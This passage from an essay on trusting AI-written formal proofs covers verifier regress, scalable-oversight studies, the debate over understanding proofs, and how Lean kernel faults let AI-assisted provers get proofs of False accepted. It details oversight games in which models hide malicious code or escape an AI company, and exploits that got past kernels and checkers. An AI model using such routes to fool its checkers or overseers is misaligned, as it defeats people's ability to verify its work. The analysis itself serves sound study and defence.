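But as another commenter pointed out, the producer in Wentworth's halting example hands over a program with no evidence that it halts, and formal proofs are useful because they supply such evidence. A customer can demand a proof along with the program, and can send back any program whose proof is too hard to check. A further comment distinguishes two problems that people both call verification. No general method can determine whether a program computes a given function, but there is one for checking a proof that it does, and the commenter guessed that the time needed might grow almost in proportion to the length of the proof.

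One of the commenters' own counterexamples shows the difference. Anyone can multiply two primes, but someone who receives only the product may have to search for a long time to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. For example, finding the factors of 8,633 by hand is tedious, but if the sender also supplies 89 and 97, the recipient only has to multiply them and check that each is prime.

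The recipient also decides what form the evidence must take. Many websites refuse ordinary HTML from users because it is hard to tell whether a given piece is harmless, and accept a simpler notation instead. Similarly, a kernel checks only terms in one small language and rejects everything else, so it doesn't have to handle every argument a brilliant prover might devise.

Christiano also replied about computer security, where Wentworth's worry is most plausible. It can be extremely hard to tell whether software has a vulnerability, but it is usually easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one, and people can use AI systems to find such claims. He had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth replied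 that people would mostly fail to notice counterexamples even if they were common, so not having seen any is very weak evidence.

Another participant raised what may be a bigger problem for Christiano's approach. A list of confirmed faults, however long, doesn't show that the rest of the code is fine. A formal proof can establish that a program, as mathematically described, behaves in a specified way on every input, and no amount of successful fault-finding supports that claim as well.

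### Who checks the checker

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has proposed that mathematicians study verifiers as they already study proofs. By a verifier he means anything that can go through a proof and confirm that the theorem follows, whether a person, a program, the whole mathematical community or a superintelligence. His central argument is that verification leads to a regress, because if a program checks the proof, something must check the program, and so on. The chain usually ends with a human being, and nobody can verify a human brain. Having a verifier check itself wouldn't help, because a faulty one might report that it was correct. Yampolskiy concludes that more checking brings people closer to certainty but can never make them completely certain.

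He then argues that nobody can fully verify an AI, because an AI could serve as a verifier and nobody can fully verify a verifier. He also suggests that more capable systems are generally harder to predict, control and verify.

The regress rules out complete certainty, and engineers who build proof assistants agree that some trust is always needed. But the regress doesn't depend on how capable the prover is. If a student and a superintelligence both submit proofs to Lean, both proofs rely on the same chain of checkers. Yampolskiy's trade-off between capability and control is a separate claim, mostly about how agents will behave in situations their designers didn't foresee, and the regress doesn't support it. He is also less pessimistic about mathematics than his conclusion might suggest. He thinks that people can get as much assurance as they are willing to put resources into, and that an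 AI verifier could recheck all the mathematics ever published.

Checking the kernel can be easier than checking a proof directly, because a kernel can be far smaller than the proofs it checks. The same kernel also checks every proof, so people don't have to examine it again for each theorem. A second, independent checker adds protection. Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one flawed proof in a thousand. If their faults are unrelated, both will accept about one flawed proof in a million.

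This calculation works for honest mistakes, but it fails if the prover searches for a flawed proof that both checkers will accept. The programmers of the two checkers may have misread the same rule in the same way, and a prover that finds the shared fault can use it every time.

The regress also has an exact counterpart in Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent, sufficiently strong formal system can prove its own consistency. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* gives the example of a program that goes through the consequences of ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, and halts if it finds a contradiction, such as a proof that 1 + 1 = 3. If ZFC is consistent, the program runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does.

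This matters very little in practice. Checking a checker means showing that the program applies its rules correctly and that the rules never lead to a contradiction. Gödel's theorem is an obstacle only to the second. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a kernel accepts a statement only when the rules allow it, because that could be true even if the rules were inconsistent.

A system's proof of its own consistency would also give no reassurance, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is consistent. Mathematicians rely on the usual axioms, or similar ones, whether they read a proof in a journal or check one in Lean, so Gödel's theorem gives them no special reason to distrust a machine's proof.

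A prover's ability would matter in one case, which is if the accepted axioms contained a contradiction that no person had found. A far more capable prover might find it and use it to prove any statement. Every step would follow the rules, and the list of axioms would look ordinary. There is no evidence of such a contradiction. It would also be hard to keep secret for long if other capable systems were looking for it, since anyone who found it could prove 1 + 1 = 3 and publish the proof.

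### Longer proofs

The claim that checking gets harder as provers improve can mean that their proofs get longer, that they get better at finding faults in the checker, or that they can offer statements with flaws that people miss. People often confuse these three claims, and the evidence for each is very different.

Longer proofs take longer to check. Yampolskiy mentions a computer proof of 200 terabytes, which was a record when he wrote. A computer that read 200 megabytes a second would need almost 12 days to read it. But a program produced that proof by working through an enormous number of cases, not through superior mathematical ability. A kernel's running time depends on the length of the proof and the calculations in it, and a tedious proof takes as long to check as an ingenious one of the same size. A better prover might reduce the checking time by finding a shorter proof.

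The prover has to write every symbol that the kernel reads. If the kernel can read as fast as the prover writes, it won't fall behind, however capable the prover becomes. Several computers can also share the work, each checking a different lemma. The kernel can still fall behind when a short step requires a huge calculation. People can set a time limit and reject any proof that exceeds it, though this will also reject some valid proofs.

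### Faults in the checker

If a checker has faults, a better prover will find more of them. Programmers have found faults in checkers before. Yampolskiy asks whether a proof could hide an attack on the verifier examining it. This is possible in principle, because the proof is input to a program, and attackers often take over programs through their input. Yudkowsky's argument applies here unchanged.

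Unlike a human rater, though, a kernel can be repaired. Once programmers correct a fault, no prover can use it again unless a later change brings it back. If they ever removed all the faults, further gains in the prover's ability would not help it get an invalid proof accepted.

Christiano's observation about security also applies unusually well to kernels. An attacker can show that a kernel is faulty just by getting it to accept a proof of `False` that uses no added axioms, so nobody has to trust the attacker's explanation. Developers can therefore use powerful AI systems to attack their own checkers and learn from every success. If the best available attackers find nothing, this is some evidence that the kernel is sound, but a more capable prover might still find something they missed. An attack like Rowhammer wouldn't need a mistake in the kernel's code, because it targets the hardware.

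### Statements with hidden shortcomings

The prover's ability matters most when the prover helps decide what the theorem states. If people write down Goldbach's conjecture themselves, the AI can't change what it means. But suppose someone asks an AI which refrigerator to buy, and the AI returns a formal proof that a particular refrigerator is the best choice for them. The kernel can confirm that the conclusion follows, but the proof must include a description of what the buyer values. Few people understand their own values well enough to tell an accurate description from a slightly wrong one.

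People could insist on writing every statement themselves, but this is often the hard part. A full software specification can take as much work as the program. In some fields, researchers spend more effort working out which theorem would be useful than proving it. People will be tempted to let the AI suggest definitions and theorems and choose the ones that look right. They would then be like the person who rates sentences from 1 to 100. Even though the kernel checks every step of the proof, the prover can still try to influence their judgement about which statements to accept.

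### Kernels and judges

A kernel accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how persuasive it is, but persuasiveness often affects a judge's decision. Mathematicians generally accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before anyone found the flaw, and he wasn't trying to deceive them. AI researchers study the more difficult case under the name "scalable oversight", which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as the search for methods that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

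Weaker judges can still be of some use. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people work on difficult tasks with help from an unreliable chatbot. These participants did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than people working without it. However, the chatbot was not trying to mislead them.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the stronger system works against its overseer. They had language models of varying ability play four games: a debate before a judge, the party game Mafia, a contest in which one side hides malicious code and the other tries to find it, and a simulated escape from an AI company. They measured ability in each game with the Elo ratings used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected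 to win about one time in eleven.

They used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability. They allowed the overseer to work through a chain of intermediate models, each supervising a slightly stronger one. The estimates were 9.4 per cent for the simulated escape, 10.0 per cent for malicious code, 13.5 per cent for Mafia and 51.7 per cent for debate. The debate figure is little better than chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The rates generally fell further for larger gaps.

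These figures don't show that more capable models are always better at deceiving. In debate and the simulated escape, stronger models did hardly any better against a given overseer, while stronger overseers did better. In the code game, more capable models succeeded more often mainly because their malicious code worked, not because it was harder to spot. Engels and colleagues prompted the models to act as adversaries instead of training them to be deceptive, and the games were much simpler than real oversight. Their percentages are rough estimates, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested.

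Researchers are trying to give judges some of the protection that a kernel has. In a debate, one AI can point out errors in another's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. This may fail if an argument is so tangled that nobody can find the error. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out conditions in 2025 under which debates remain sound even with such arguments. Like the theorems about interactive proofs, these results apply only when their conditions are met.

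Before the four main games, Engels and colleagues tried their method on a simpler one. Two players take turns to raise a count by 1, 2, 3 or 4, and whoever says 21 wins. The player who starts can always win, even against a stronger opponent, by saying 1, then 6, 11, 16 and 21, because whatever the opponent adds, the player can add enough to make 5. Models' performance improved with capability until they discovered this strategy, then levelled off. Similarly, no prover, however capable, can get a false theorem past a correct kernel. But a person reading pages of definitions written by an AI has no such strategy, and is in a position closer to that of the overseers in the four main games.

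## The view that a proof nobody understands is not enough

Someone can know that a theorem holds without having any idea why. This hardly matters for `even_plus_even`, because anyone curious can read the proof, but it matters more when a proof is too long to read in a lifetime. Some philosophers have argued that such a proof gives people only the kind of knowledge that comes from experiments. Many mathematicians accept that it establishes the theorem but say it leaves out most of what they wanted from a proof.

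### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map in which neighbouring regions must have different colours. They showed that if some maps needed five colours, the smallest of them would contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of regions. The computer then confirmed, for each arrangement, that a map containing it can be coloured with four colours if every smaller map can, so no smallest exception can exist. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) gives the number of arrangements as 1,936, while *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, by the philosophers Duede and Davey, gives it as 1,834. The computer ran for more than a month, and nobody has since found a proof that people can check without a computer.

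Three years later the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the proof had changed the nature of mathematical knowledge. His argument, as Duede and Davey present it, goes roughly like this:

1. No mathematician can go through the whole proof step by step.
2. Anyone who accepts the theorem therefore relies on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true outputs.
3. This premise is about how a piece of equipment behaves, so only experience can support it.
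4. Knowledge that relies on such a premise is empirical.

Tymoczko accepted that people know the theorem but denied that they know it a priori, meaning by reasoning alone. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that mathematics had in some sense always been empirical, and that Appel and Haken had therefore done nothing philosophically new.

In 1998, Tyler Burge denied that the mathematicians rely on any premise about computers. He compared the computer with memory. Halfway through a long proof, a mathematician may remember having already proved a lemma and carry on. They infer the theorem from the reasoning they remember, not from the fact that they remember it, so they don't need evidence about how good their memory is. Burge thinks people are entitled to rely on memory in this way unless they have a reason to doubt it. He extends the entitlement to a program that carries out people's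 own reasoning for them. Appel and Haken knew what their program was doing with each arrangement and could have done the same by hand, given enough time. They had to test the program, but the tests are not part of the argument for the theorem.

This defence doesn't cover an AI that just gives an answer. Burge discussed a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has always been right before, people have good inductive grounds for believing the next claim, but they lack the a priori grounds that Appel and Haken had. Duede and Davey put neural networks in the same category. They imagine one that has learned from examples to recognise maps that need only four colours and has never made a mistake in tests. If it classified all of Appel and Haken's cases as four-colourable, people would have a strong reason to believe the theorem. But nobody could say what procedure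 the network had followed, so nobody could treat its work as their own reasoning done by machine.

Duede and Davey's solution is to have the AI write its proof in a form that an ordinary program can check. In their view, if people understand the program and it checks proofs as they would, its acceptance of a proof gives them a priori knowledge of the theorem. People don't need to understand the proof, which may be too long for anyone to read, or how the AI found it.

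Tymoczko and Burge disagree about whether the computer's reliability is a premise of the argument or only a condition for the argument to work. This matters less in practice than it seems, because Burge's entitlement lapses when people have a reason for doubt, and programmers have found faults in kernels. Anyone who knows this will want to know which version accepted the proof and whether an independent checker agreed, and the answers are empirical evidence. The same applies to proofs that people check by reading. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer found a serious flaw that took him another year to repair. If knowing about past mistakes makes knowledge empirical, then Detlefsen and Luker are right and most of mathematics is empirical too. None of these philosophers thinks that people must be able to read a proof to know that the theorem is true.

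According to Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, mathematicians' confidence in the four-colour theorem grew over decades, helped by a simpler computer-assisted proof in 1997 and a formal proof in 2005. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recalled that people had been very upset about the use of a computer, but said the theorem is now in textbooks and everyone accepts it.

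### The Kepler conjecture

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. Their proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who after four years said they were 99 per cent sure that the proof was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, but they could not certify it as a whole.

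Hales decided to have a machine check it. His project, Flyspeck, began in January 2003 and finished in August 2014. The Indian Express reports his estimate that it took about 20 work-years and produced around 500,000 lines. Yu and Jia add that those lines expand into hundreds of millions of basic steps when the kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, checks them. At a thousand steps an hour, which they consider generous, a mathematician would need centuries to read them all.

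The referees were experts and had years, but they could not check that much material without losing track. A kernel can, though a more brilliant referee might still be unable to. A check can even help the person who found the proof. In 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze challenged the Lean community to check a theorem by him and Dustin Clausen because he wasn't entirely sure of it, and the community succeeded.

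In both cases, though, people had designed the argument. Hales knew why his proof was supposed to work, and his team would probably have noticed if the formal version had started to prove something else. If a far more capable AI wrote a proof, perhaps nobody would have that knowledge. The kernel would check the proof in the same way, but people would be less able to catch their own mistakes in anything the kernel does not check.

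### Why mathematicians want more than the answer

Although Scholze benefited from a machine check, he says in a statement published by the University of Edinburgh that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding. William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, had made the best-known case for this view in his essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. According to Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding rather than how they prove theorems, and saw their work as finding ways for people to understand and think about mathematics.

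By this standard, OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem was a disappointment, at least at first. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long looked for a case in which they break down. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had found one, after about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours. It published a 166-page manuscript and a Lean proof. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) generally believed the result because the Lean code compiled, although a preprint argues that the code does not follow the manuscript's argument. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the manuscript doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine.

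These reactions came within two weeks of the announcement, and some critics had a stake in the matter. Tristan Buckmaster, who called the paper terribly written, had been working on the same problem with a collaborator at Anthropic, and he admitted that his own rushed paper wasn't very well written either. Gómez-Serrano expected OpenAI's proof to help the field after "some serious re-writing". He was criticizing the writing, which people can fix, and not claiming that the argument was beyond human comprehension. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, the number theorist Calegari (2026) similarly found some tremendous ideas, atrocious writing, and a few outright errors in the more than 700 papers that OpenAI released in October.

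On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration on the conflict between AI companies' goals and their own. Terence Tao, who signed it, posted the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The medallists argue that solving famous problems was only ever a proxy for insight. In the past, a solution was a sure sign of new ideas, and other mathematicians discussed and simplified it for years until, ideally, a student could learn it from a textbook. AI can now produce "true/false" answers without this process, and the medallists fear that a flood of them could do more harm than good.

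In an October lecture, *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) explained why solving problems used to be a good proxy for understanding. When proofs were scarce, solving a hard problem usually took considerable human expertise, so people could reward solutions and get understanding as well. Now that AI makes proofs abundant, they can get a solution without the understanding.

Mathematicians also use their understanding of a proof to solve other problems. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) describes trying for many years to solve a problem that Maryna Viazovska eventually solved. He would have liked to solve it himself, but her solution opened up lines of work to which he could contribute. Failed attempts can be useful too. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao counts instructive dead ends and the expertise researchers develop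 along the way among the side effects of slow human proofs. An AI may also reach many dead ends, but people learn from them only if someone records them in a usable form.

An answer can be worth having even if nobody understands the proof. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that one of OpenAI's proofs simplified his own research, even though he didn't know whether anyone understood it, according to Vedomosti's *FT*, a summary of a Financial Times report. The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy said that AI had helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that he would probably have died without knowing the answer otherwise. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) values the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. A formal proof provides reliability whether or not anyone can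 read it.

Cohn would reply that understanding and usefulness can't be separated, because people who don't understand a subject tend to ask the wrong questions about it. This seems right about choosing questions, but Kim's case is a counterexample to the general claim. Researchers in his field had already worked out which statement would be useful, so the answer helped him even without an explanation of why it was true. The next useful question may be harder to find if nobody knows why the last answer was true.

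Some people wonder whether mathematics will run out of questions. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask in *After Math* whether AI might "solve" mathematics, as many say it has solved chess and Go. Calegari thinks this comparison misunderstands mathematics. An AI that settled every open problem in the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures linking different parts of mathematics, would no more have solved number theory than the periodic table solved chemistry.

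### What a lack of understanding does to trust

Most of these losses don't make the theorem less certain. A correct kernel's acceptance is equally strong evidence for the theorem even if the proof offers no ideas for other problems, or if the accompanying manuscript is unreadable or fails to credit earlier work. Mathematicians can reasonably object to these faults without doubting the result.

A wrong definition is different, because it can make people trust a theorem that isn't the one they wanted. They can find the mistake by reading the statement, without understanding the proof, but reading the proof sometimes exposes it too. With the faulty definition of an even number from earlier, `∃ k, n = k`, the prover can show that *x* + *y* is "even" just by offering *x* + *y* itself as *k*. The proof never uses the assumptions that *x* and *y* are even, and anyone who read it would ask why not.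 The proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026 has roughly 17 million lines of Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, and nobody will notice an unused assumption by reading them. When people can't read the proof, they have to check the statement more carefully.

Understanding a proof also gives people a reason to believe the theorem without relying on the kernel. If a fault in the kernel let through a false theorem, a mathematician who tried to explain the proof to a colleague might get stuck at the bad step. An independent checker is much more thorough than a mathematician about small errors, but it may share the kernel's fault. A simpler proof also helps, because more people can go through it.

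The risk is greater outside mathematics. In a talk in October 2026, reported in ITHome's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给 AI，危险可能很快到来*, Tao worried that people who delegate their thinking to AI can no longer be sure that a solution is what they wanted. He considered the risk fairly contained in pure mathematics, because people can check proofs formally. For power grids or drug development, an AI's solution could be correct in the mathematical model but exploit a gap between the model and the real world. Engineers who understood how the solution worked would have a better chance of spotting this.

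Damage to the training of new mathematicians takes the longest to affect trust. The medallists note that they often give students problems mainly to develop their skills. Cohn argues that nobody can acquire deep understanding passively, however good the teacher or the book, because people have to investigate and reconstruct ideas themselves. If students stop doing this because an AI always solves the problems first, the theorems already proved will remain just as certain. But somebody has to be able to read a new statement and notice when a definition is slightly wrong, and people learn to do that by working with definitions. Without this skill, mathematicians could still use kernels to check that proofs are valid, but they would gradually become less able to tell what the proofs establish.

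### Whether understanding takes an equal mind

Finding a proof usually takes far more ability than following someone's explanation of it. Cohn was able to build on Viazovska's proof even though he couldn't find it himself. Undergraduates learn ideas that took the best mathematicians of earlier centuries decades to develop, and the medallists say this is what normally happens to successful ideas.

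Readers as clever as a proof's author may still not be able to follow it from the original text without help. Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the *abc* conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Cohn hasn't studied the proof and supposes, for the sake of argument, that it is valid. The mathematical community, which includes people of the highest ability, still hasn't been able to understand the papers fully. If the proof is wrong, there may be nothing to understand. With a formal proof, readers would at least have known that their effort was not going to waste.

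These examples compare people with other people. A far more capable AI might use ideas that depend on keeping hundreds of conditions in mind at once, and no explanation would make that comfortable for a human. But people already divide up proofs that are too big for one person. Buzzard mentions papers with 20 authors who each understand only their own part. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra, takes up about ten thousand journal pages. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gives it as an example of a proof that no individual can fully absorb. He expects that it may likewise take a community of mathematicians to interpret what an AI produces. However, human authors had already understood each part of the classification,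 whereas the community interpreting an AI's proof would be starting from nothing.

The AI could help by explaining its own proof. Cohn finds that current models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions, and that their proofs are often messy and needlessly complicated. Tao's lecture suggests this is because AI companies concentrated on solving mathematical problems, partly because proofs can be tested objectively for correctness, and AI does far worse on subjective tasks. A proof checker's kernel can't test whether an explanation is good. If companies train models on people's ratings of explanations, the models may learn to produce ones that only seem clear, which is Yudkowsky's problem again. Tao told Live Science that bad writing used to be a sign of a bad mathematician, but that AI has made this sign unreliable.

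A false explanation of a correct formal proof is less dangerous than a false proof, because the theorem is still proved, but it would still mislead anyone who tried to build on it. Readers can guard against this by testing their understanding. For example, they can use the explanation to work out what happens when they drop an assumption, or to prove a related theorem, and have the kernel check the result. Someone who can do this has learned something useful from the proof, even if they could never have found it themselves.

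### Proofs that may have no short explanation

Better writing can't make a proof easier to understand if no shorter version of the proof exists. Yu and Jia cite speed-up results like Gödel's and think it plausible that AI provers are producing proofs that nobody could shorten substantially. Machine-generated proofs often have little visible structure, whereas older giant proofs usually had a hierarchy of lemmas that people could summarise.

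The worry is partly justified. An explanation that would convince a careful reader by itself is a proof with the routine steps left out. Restoring those steps makes it longer, as Hales found, but only by a limited amount if a reader could fill each gap in a reasonable time. So a theorem whose shortest formal proof is astronomically long can't have a short explanation that is also complete.

However, the length of an AI's formal proof is poor evidence that a theorem is like this. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but it followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof that people had already worked out and understood. An incomplete explanation can also be very useful. A student can learn in an afternoon why the four-colour theorem reduces to checking a finite list of arrangements, and leave the checking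 to a computer.

Logicians have methods for getting more out of difficult proofs. Proof mining, for example, extracts concrete information, such as a numerical bound, from a proof that only seemed to show that something exists. Yu and Jia caution that such methods may fail on proofs that lack some regularity. They propose that every proof come with at least one simplified version that its reader has the time and ability to go through. They concede that this may be impossible for some proofs, which would divide mathematics into parts that people can and can't understand. There is also no agreed way to measure how much meaning a simplified version loses.

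Some proofs may be impossible to understand however intelligent the reader is, and the proof that the fifth Schur number is 160 may be one of them. The numbers from 1 to 160 can be sorted into five groups so that no group contains two numbers and their sum, even if the two numbers are the same, but the numbers from 1 to 161 can't. The statement is easy to understand, but the proof takes up two petabytes, and a program produced it by working through cases. Nobody has shown that a shorter proof doesn't exist. If none exists, being as intelligent as the prover wouldn't help anyone understand why the answer is 160, because there would be no better explanation than the cases themselves.

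## Whether a capable prover can get a false theorem past the checker

When nobody can follow a proof, belief in the theorem depends on the checker, and checkers have faults. A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. One such bug is enough to get any statement accepted, since anything follows from `False`.

For decades this was mostly a theoretical worry. In 2016, Paulson knew of no published machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false, according to a remark quoted in *Talk on Formal Verification* (Carneiro, 2016). In December 2025, Rute (2025) told other Lean users that AI systems had rarely exploited Lean's quirks to make a proof look believable, though he thought this could become more common. In 2026 people began using capable AI systems to look for faults, and they found quite a few.

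### The first searches

In March 2026 a search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced seven proofs of `False` in Rocq. It produced none in Lean's official kernel but some in independent Lean checkers. The search had more expert help with some systems than with others, so the counts don't show that Lean was sounder than Rocq.

In July, Patrick Hulin found a fault in Lean's official kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model from OpenAI. Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting the fault requires a malicious metaprogram (a program that builds Lean code or proofs) running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already has more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's developers, had made the same point earlier, calling running metaprograms in the kernel's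 process inherently problematic for absolute soundness (Adjedj and Ullrich, 2023).

Hulin's fault did not affect comparator, which replays the exported proof where the prover's code can't reach it. Three days after the fix, someone published a proof that did get past comparator.

### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Mathematicians have failed to settle the conjecture for nearly a century.

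On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Nanoda is the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. The developers' postmortem, which skybrian quoted at length on the forum Tildes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the false proof to two unrelated faults.

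The fault in the official kernel concerned data types that contain themselves. A tree, for example, can consist of a label and a list of smaller trees, so its definition mentions "list of trees". To process this definition, the kernel replaces the inner list with a helper type and checks the helper. But some container types have a parameter that they never use. The replacement dropped that parameter, so the kernel never checked the expression the user had supplied for it. A prover could supply an expression that made no sense and use the resulting type to prove `False`.

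Lean's front end, which translates what users type, does check this parameter, so the attack required a metaprogram that sent the definition straight to the kernel. Comparator couldn't catch the attack because the exported proof included the bad definition, and comparator replayed it through the same faulty kernel.

Nanoda checked the parameter, but when an expression extracted a field from a record, nanoda did not confirm that the expression named the right type of record. The nonsensical expression in Kumar's proof named the wrong type, so the old version of nanoda accepted it, while the official kernel skipped it.

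On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a small proof of `False` and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later, and Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements. The developers released the corrected version, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the same day. Jeremy Chen had already reported the fault in nanoda, Bailey's checker, and it had been fixed a week before Gopinathan's report.

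One proof exploited a fault that someone else had reported only days earlier. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that several bugs of this sort turned up at once because strong models had become able to find them.

The postmortem attributes the official kernel's fault to a programming error, not a flaw in Lean's theory. It also concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both programs up to date, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs to pass both checkers. This is true, but anyone who had not updated nanoda that week would have seen both accept the proof. It also helped that the proof claimed to disprove the famous Collatz conjecture, which was bound to attract suspicion. A false lemma in a less active field might have gone unexamined for much longer.

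### More faults in August and September

The developers later fixed other bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released on 10 August, lists five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and one further possible bug. Proofs exploiting two of the five could get past comparator when it used only the official kernel.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more routes to a proof of `False`, which he had found with the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), released on 14 September, describes them. All three require an input that nobody would write by accident, but they otherwise have little in common.

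One fault was in the kernel's record of past comparisons. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal, and its test sometimes misses that they are. It might confirm that *A* equals *B* and *B* equals *C*, yet fail to confirm that *A* equals *C*. To save time, the kernel stored its successful comparisons and combined them, so its answer about *A* and *C* depended on what it had compared before. A crafted input could make the kernel give different answers at two stages of building the same definition. The two parts of the definition then disagreed, which made `False` provable. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from this fault, and nanoda rejected both.

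Nanoda accepted the bogus proof that exploited another of the faults. Lean treats all proofs of a statement as interchangeable, so it has to stop users from extracting data that would tell two proofs apart. To do this, the kernel must determine whether an expression is a proof. When it couldn't determine this, it treated the expression as "not a proof" instead of rejecting it. Nanoda made the same mistake, so updating both checkers would not have helped. This case is worse for the independent-checker defence than the Collatz one, because the prover needed only a single fault to get past both checkers.

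The last fault was in Lean's runtime, the software that the kernel runs on. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory, and it stored each count as a 32-bit number, which returns to zero after about 4.3 billion. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make a count overflow, corrupt the kernel's memory and obtain a proof of `False`. Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were not affected.

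### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

The security company Trail of Bits found a different kind of weakness in September, shortly after Anthropic announced its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the company showed a proof only a few lines long, with Lean's usual marks of success beside it. Its researchers came across the fault while testing a new method of code review with GPT-5.6.

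The kernel worked correctly here. Lean also lets users settle a calculation by running compiled code, which is much faster than using the kernel. The fault was in a function that extracts part of a text string. If a user asked for one byte at a position extremely far past the end of the string, the function's definition in Lean gave an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Someone could use the definition to prove that the result was empty, use the compiled code to "prove" that it wasn't, and derive Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction.

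A reader could have caught this by running `#print axioms`, which listed a fourth axiom beside the standard three, showing that the proof relied on compiled code. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report. A volunteer's fix for the remaining mismatch came five days after the report.

This kind of weakness is hard to eliminate function by function. According to Lean's manual, a proof that uses compiled evaluation relies on the compiler and on every library function for which someone has supplied a faster replacement. Each replacement must behave exactly like the definition it replaces. People who accept only the three standard axioms avoid the problem entirely, but they lose some legitimate proofs that use compiled code for heavy calculations.

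### What a separate process protects against

Reading the axiom list exposes the Fermat trick but none of the kernel faults, because a proof of `False` that a faulty kernel accepts need not use any unusual axiom. A tool called lean4checker replays a project's stored proofs through the kernel, which catches programs that added a theorem to Lean without having the kernel check it. But lean4checker does not check the format of the stored files, so a skilled attacker could get past it with a malformed one.

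Comparator was designed with that attacker in mind, so it reads only the exported proof and doesn't load the files that Lean stores after building the submission. Lean maps those files directly into memory, where a bad pointer could do damage. Comparator also compares every definition that the theorem's statement uses with the original, so the prover can't change one without being noticed.

Comparator's guarantee has conditions. Lean's *Comparator* documentation warns users not to compile the submitted proof beforehand, because its code could alter the trusted file and make them appear to have requested a different theorem. The sandbox must also be secure, and the recommended command includes a workaround for a known weakness in it. Finally, the official kernel must be correct or, if the user also turns on nanoda, at least one of the two kernels must be.

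In July neither kernel was correct until nanoda was fixed, and in September both were found to share a fault. The condition is stricter than necessary, because users are safe as long as no single false proof gets past both kernels, but the July and September proofs did get past both.

### Why two checkers are not twice as hard to fool

The earlier figure of one in a million assumes that the two checkers fail independently. It is *p*², where *p* is the one-in-a-thousand probability that a single checker accepts a flawed proof. In general, the probability that both accept a flawed proof is *p* × *q*, where *q* is the probability that the second checker accepts a flawed proof that the first has accepted. If *q* is one in ten, the probability that both accept it is one in ten thousand, a hundred times the earlier figure.

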